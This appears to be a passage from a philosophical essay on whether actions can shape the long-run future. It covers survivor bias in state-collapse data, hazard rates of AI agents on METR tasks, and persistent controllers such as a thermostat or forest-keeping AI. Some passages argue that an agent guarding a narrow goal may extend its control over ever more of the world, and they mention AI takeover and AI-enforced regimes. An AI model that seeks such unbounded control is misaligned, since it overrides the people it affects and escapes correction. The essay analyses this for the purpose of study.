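*The vulnerability of aging states* reports that the risk of a premodern state ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off. The sample covered 324 states over five millennia, and the rise was steep, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

The average risk of ending can fall over time even if no institution becomes safer, because the fragile ones tend to end first. If half of 1,000 institutions have a constant 2% risk of ending each year and the other half a constant 0.1%, about 1% of them end in the first year. After a century most of the fragile ones have gone, and only about 0.3% of the survivors end each year. For the same reason, the risk to each old state could still have been rising even though the average risk among them was level.

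Ord makes a similar point about a single object. Someone who has no idea of an institution's failure rate but sees it survive for 98 years might reasonably put its risk of failing in the next year at 1%. After 998 years, the estimate would be 0.1%. The observer has learned that the institution was probably sturdy all along, but has no evidence that it grew sturdier. This distinction may not matter much for forecasting how long the institution will last, but it matters a great deal to the claim that leaders can make themselves safer in every period, because that claim is about cause and effect.

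Researchers have run into the same problem with AI agents. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how often agents succeed at tasks that take people from seconds to many hours. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. Ord gave up that view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because a new analysis had found that the risk fell as a task went on for every model.

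Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replied that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show whether an agent's risk of failure falls during a task. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be easy ones, and the risk will appear to fall even if it is constant within each task.

Running each task twice shows whether the risk of failure per minute stays constant or falls as a task goes on. If it is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task involve as much risk as one attempt at a two-hour task, so an agent should succeed on both short attempts about as often as it succeeds on the long one. If the risk falls, the second hour of the long task is safer than the first, so the agent should succeed more often on the single long attempt than on both short ones.

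In METR's data, the typical leading model succeeded in both of two attempts at a task about as often as it succeeded in a single attempt at a task only 1.3 or 1.4 times as long. That suggests the risk of failure rises during a task, as it would if mistakes compounded. But the result for the newer data disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed people doing. The inference also depends on the two attempts being independent, and on a two-hour task being like a one-hour task that continues. A better test would give agents the same task at several lengths, many times each.

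We could observe only one history of a world government, so its survival would be weak evidence that its risk was falling. Suppose it survives for 1,000 years. The table gives a 35% chance of this if the risk stayed at 10% a century, and 81% if it started at 10% and halved every century, so survival is only 2.3 times as likely if the risk was falling. Near misses would be better evidence because they are more common than collapses. If plots against the government became rarer, spread less far before they were stopped and took less time to recover from, its risk would probably be falling. But these trends would provide no evidence about a danger that had not yet appeared.

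### Whether a persistent agent is another attractor state

Longtermists had already responded to washing out by looking for attractor states. A world with a durable controller fits the definition of an attractor state, because it tends to return to the same condition when disturbed. In that sense, the reply from repeated correction is a special case of the older answer.

MacAskill distinguishes two situations that people call lock-in. In the first, nobody has a way out, and in the second, those with power could change society but keep choosing to shape it in the same way. MacAskill thinks that some of the most important cases are of the second kind, and that a definition that requires escape to be impossible would exclude them. Extinction is an example of the first kind, because the people who have died cannot undo it. The forest that an AI system replants after every fire is an example of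 the second, since it lasts only because the system keeps replanting it.

Many more things could last if an agent of this kind defends them. On the putting green, the ball stays put only in a hole, but a person who keeps pushing it back can hold it on any mark. Tarsney raises the possibility that good institutions could last if somebody took exactly the right series of steps to protect them, and that we know too little to work out those steps. An agent that keeps watching does not need to know the steps in advance, because it can choose each one after seeing the result of the last.

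This durability can also end suddenly. A keeper that has defended the forest for centuries can fell it in a season if it changes its mind. On this reply, then, the forest's persistence depends on the keeper's power and goal.

An effect can last even if no particular thing stays the same. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China dominates the world after superintelligence arrives. The government might change beyond recognition in either case, but which country dominated at first could still affect how well things go.

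### The founding act and the later acts

The thermostat shows why it is hard to say whose effect a defended state is. If the thermostat in the leaky room skips one correction, the room is a degree too cool for one step, and the next correction fixes it. If the thermostat had never been installed, the room would never have become warm. The effect of nearly every act of a persistent agent therefore washes out quickly, as the original argument predicted, because a later act would have made up for its absence. Creating the agent is also a single intervention, but its effect does not wash out in this way.

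The founder does not deserve all the credit, though. The room would be cold if either the installation or the whole series of later corrections were missing, so their contributions cannot be shares that add up to 100%.

For someone making a decision, the shares don't matter. A founder who creates a keeper with a 1% annual failure rate can expect about 100 years of forest and should count all of them. Suppose an engineer in year 50 finds a way to halve the failure rate. The forest's expected remaining life rises from 100 years to 200, and the engineer should count the additional 100. Both calculations are correct, because each compares what would happen with and without one person's choice.

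Responsibility is harder to divide, and probably depends on how free the later agents are. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States might turn out to have shaped the very long-run future. They put liberal values into a constitution, those values have lasted in modified form for over 250 years, and AGI might enforce them worldwide. But generations of judges, voters and soldiers could have abandoned the constitution, and some of them changed it substantially. The founders also deserve less credit if other countries would have spread similar values without them.

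More of a state's persistence would be the founders' effect if they could design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and points out that a dictator would not need to watch citizens built to approve of the regime. Those citizens would keep choosing the dictator's society as a result of the founding act, whereas later Americans had their own reasons to keep the constitution.

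### A lasting effect can be a small one

An agent's effects vary in breadth as well as duration. Tarsney notes that anyone can make a difference that will probably last a million years by burying a non-corroding object deep underground. Hardly anything else in the world would change as a result. A controller's effect can be just as narrow. The thermostat keeps one room at one temperature, which people walking past the house may never notice.

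If an effect's breadth stays constant, dividing the failure rate by ten multiplies the total effect over time by ten. The increase is much larger if the effect spreads. In Tarsney's model of space settlement, the number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so dividing the failure rate by ten can multiply the total by 10,000.

An agent with a narrow goal can still have wide effects because of what it does to protect that goal. To keep a room warm for a few years, it needs a heater and some electricity. To keep the room warm for a century, it also needs spare parts and a cooperative owner. To reduce its failure rate to one in a million per year, it has to guard against floods, wars, the collapse of the power grid and anyone who might demolish the house, and each danger it removes extends its control further beyond the room.

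How far the agent extends its defences depends on how much it will do for a little more certainty. If it accepts a 1% risk each year, or may spend only a fixed budget, it can leave the rest of the city alone. If it prefers any reduction in risk, whatever the harm to others, its goal sets no limit on its defences.

Groups also have less need to interfere with one another when defence is naturally easy. MacAskill suggests that a star system may be far easier to defend than to conquer. Many groups could then each hold their own stars indefinitely without disarming the others. Their effects on their neighbours might be small, except that latecomers would have no stars left to claim.

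### Control washes out other people's effects

Suppose a visitor to the leaky room lights a fire that warms it by 5 degrees. With no thermostat, 1.7 degrees of that warmth remain after ten steps. In the perfectly insulated room, all 5 degrees would remain indefinitely. In either room, a thermostat that can cool as well as heat would remove the 5 degrees at the next step.

Repeated correction thus makes the controller's effect last by removing other people's effects. The people who rebuilt Hiroshima countered the bombing's effects on the city in this way. Correction can also cancel welcome contributions. If a government is determined that a city will have 5,000 hospital beds and a donor pays for 100 of them, the government may build 100 fewer. The donor still has an effect, through whatever the government does with the money it saves.

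People who want to change a controlled quantity for long have to change the controller. A visitor who wants a lasting change in a room's temperature, for example, can turn the thermostat's dial, break the thermostat or persuade the owner to remove it. In a world with a few very capable controllers, influence over the future would depend mainly on access to them, and ordinary acts would wash out faster than they do today.

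Under the conditions that MacAskill describes as helping a regime to last, the regime would no longer face rivals, rebels, inventors or new generations. These groups also make up most of the people who might otherwise change the future. MacAskill worries in particular that if moral progress depends on new people growing up with fresh views, as the physicist Max Planck thought scientific progress did, it could stop once each generation can design the views of the next.

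A controller that keeps only the forest standing leaves people free to do as they like about schools, music and medicine, and their acts in those areas will last or wash out as before. How much others lose depends on how many things the controller holds and how tightly.

### Foreseeable success and unforeseeable value

An observer may be able to predict that a capable agent will reach its goal without being able to say whether this is good. Suppose the tree-planting system is so well protected that there will almost certainly be a forest on the land in the year 3000. The observer can then predict the one feature of the far future that matters for the system's goal, but may not know whether people living then will treasure the forest or be short of food and need the land for crops.

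For MacAskill, therefore, persistence is not enough to answer the washing-out argument. The effect must be one that could easily not have happened, last for a good part of civilisation's future, and change how good we should expect that future to be. A perfectly defended forest meets the first two conditions but may not meet the third.

Tarsney raises the same worry about civilisation. Its survival might be a very lasting effect but have little value on balance, because its institutions and morals shifted back and forth between good and bad. Tarsney doubts this, since the good and the bad would have to balance almost exactly. MacAskill points out that this sort of scepticism also undermines the case for preventing an AI takeover. The AI systems would probably build their own civilisation, and someone who thinks we can't compare one inhabited future with another has no grounds for calling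 theirs worse.

A long duration multiplies the expected value of each year. If the forest is equally likely to bring one unit of benefit or one unit of harm each year, its expected value is zero, even if it lasts a million years. If benefit is slightly more likely, at 51% to 49%, the expected value over a million years is 20,000 units of benefit. If those odds are reversed, it is 20,000 units of harm. The keeper's reliability is not evidence of which odds are right.
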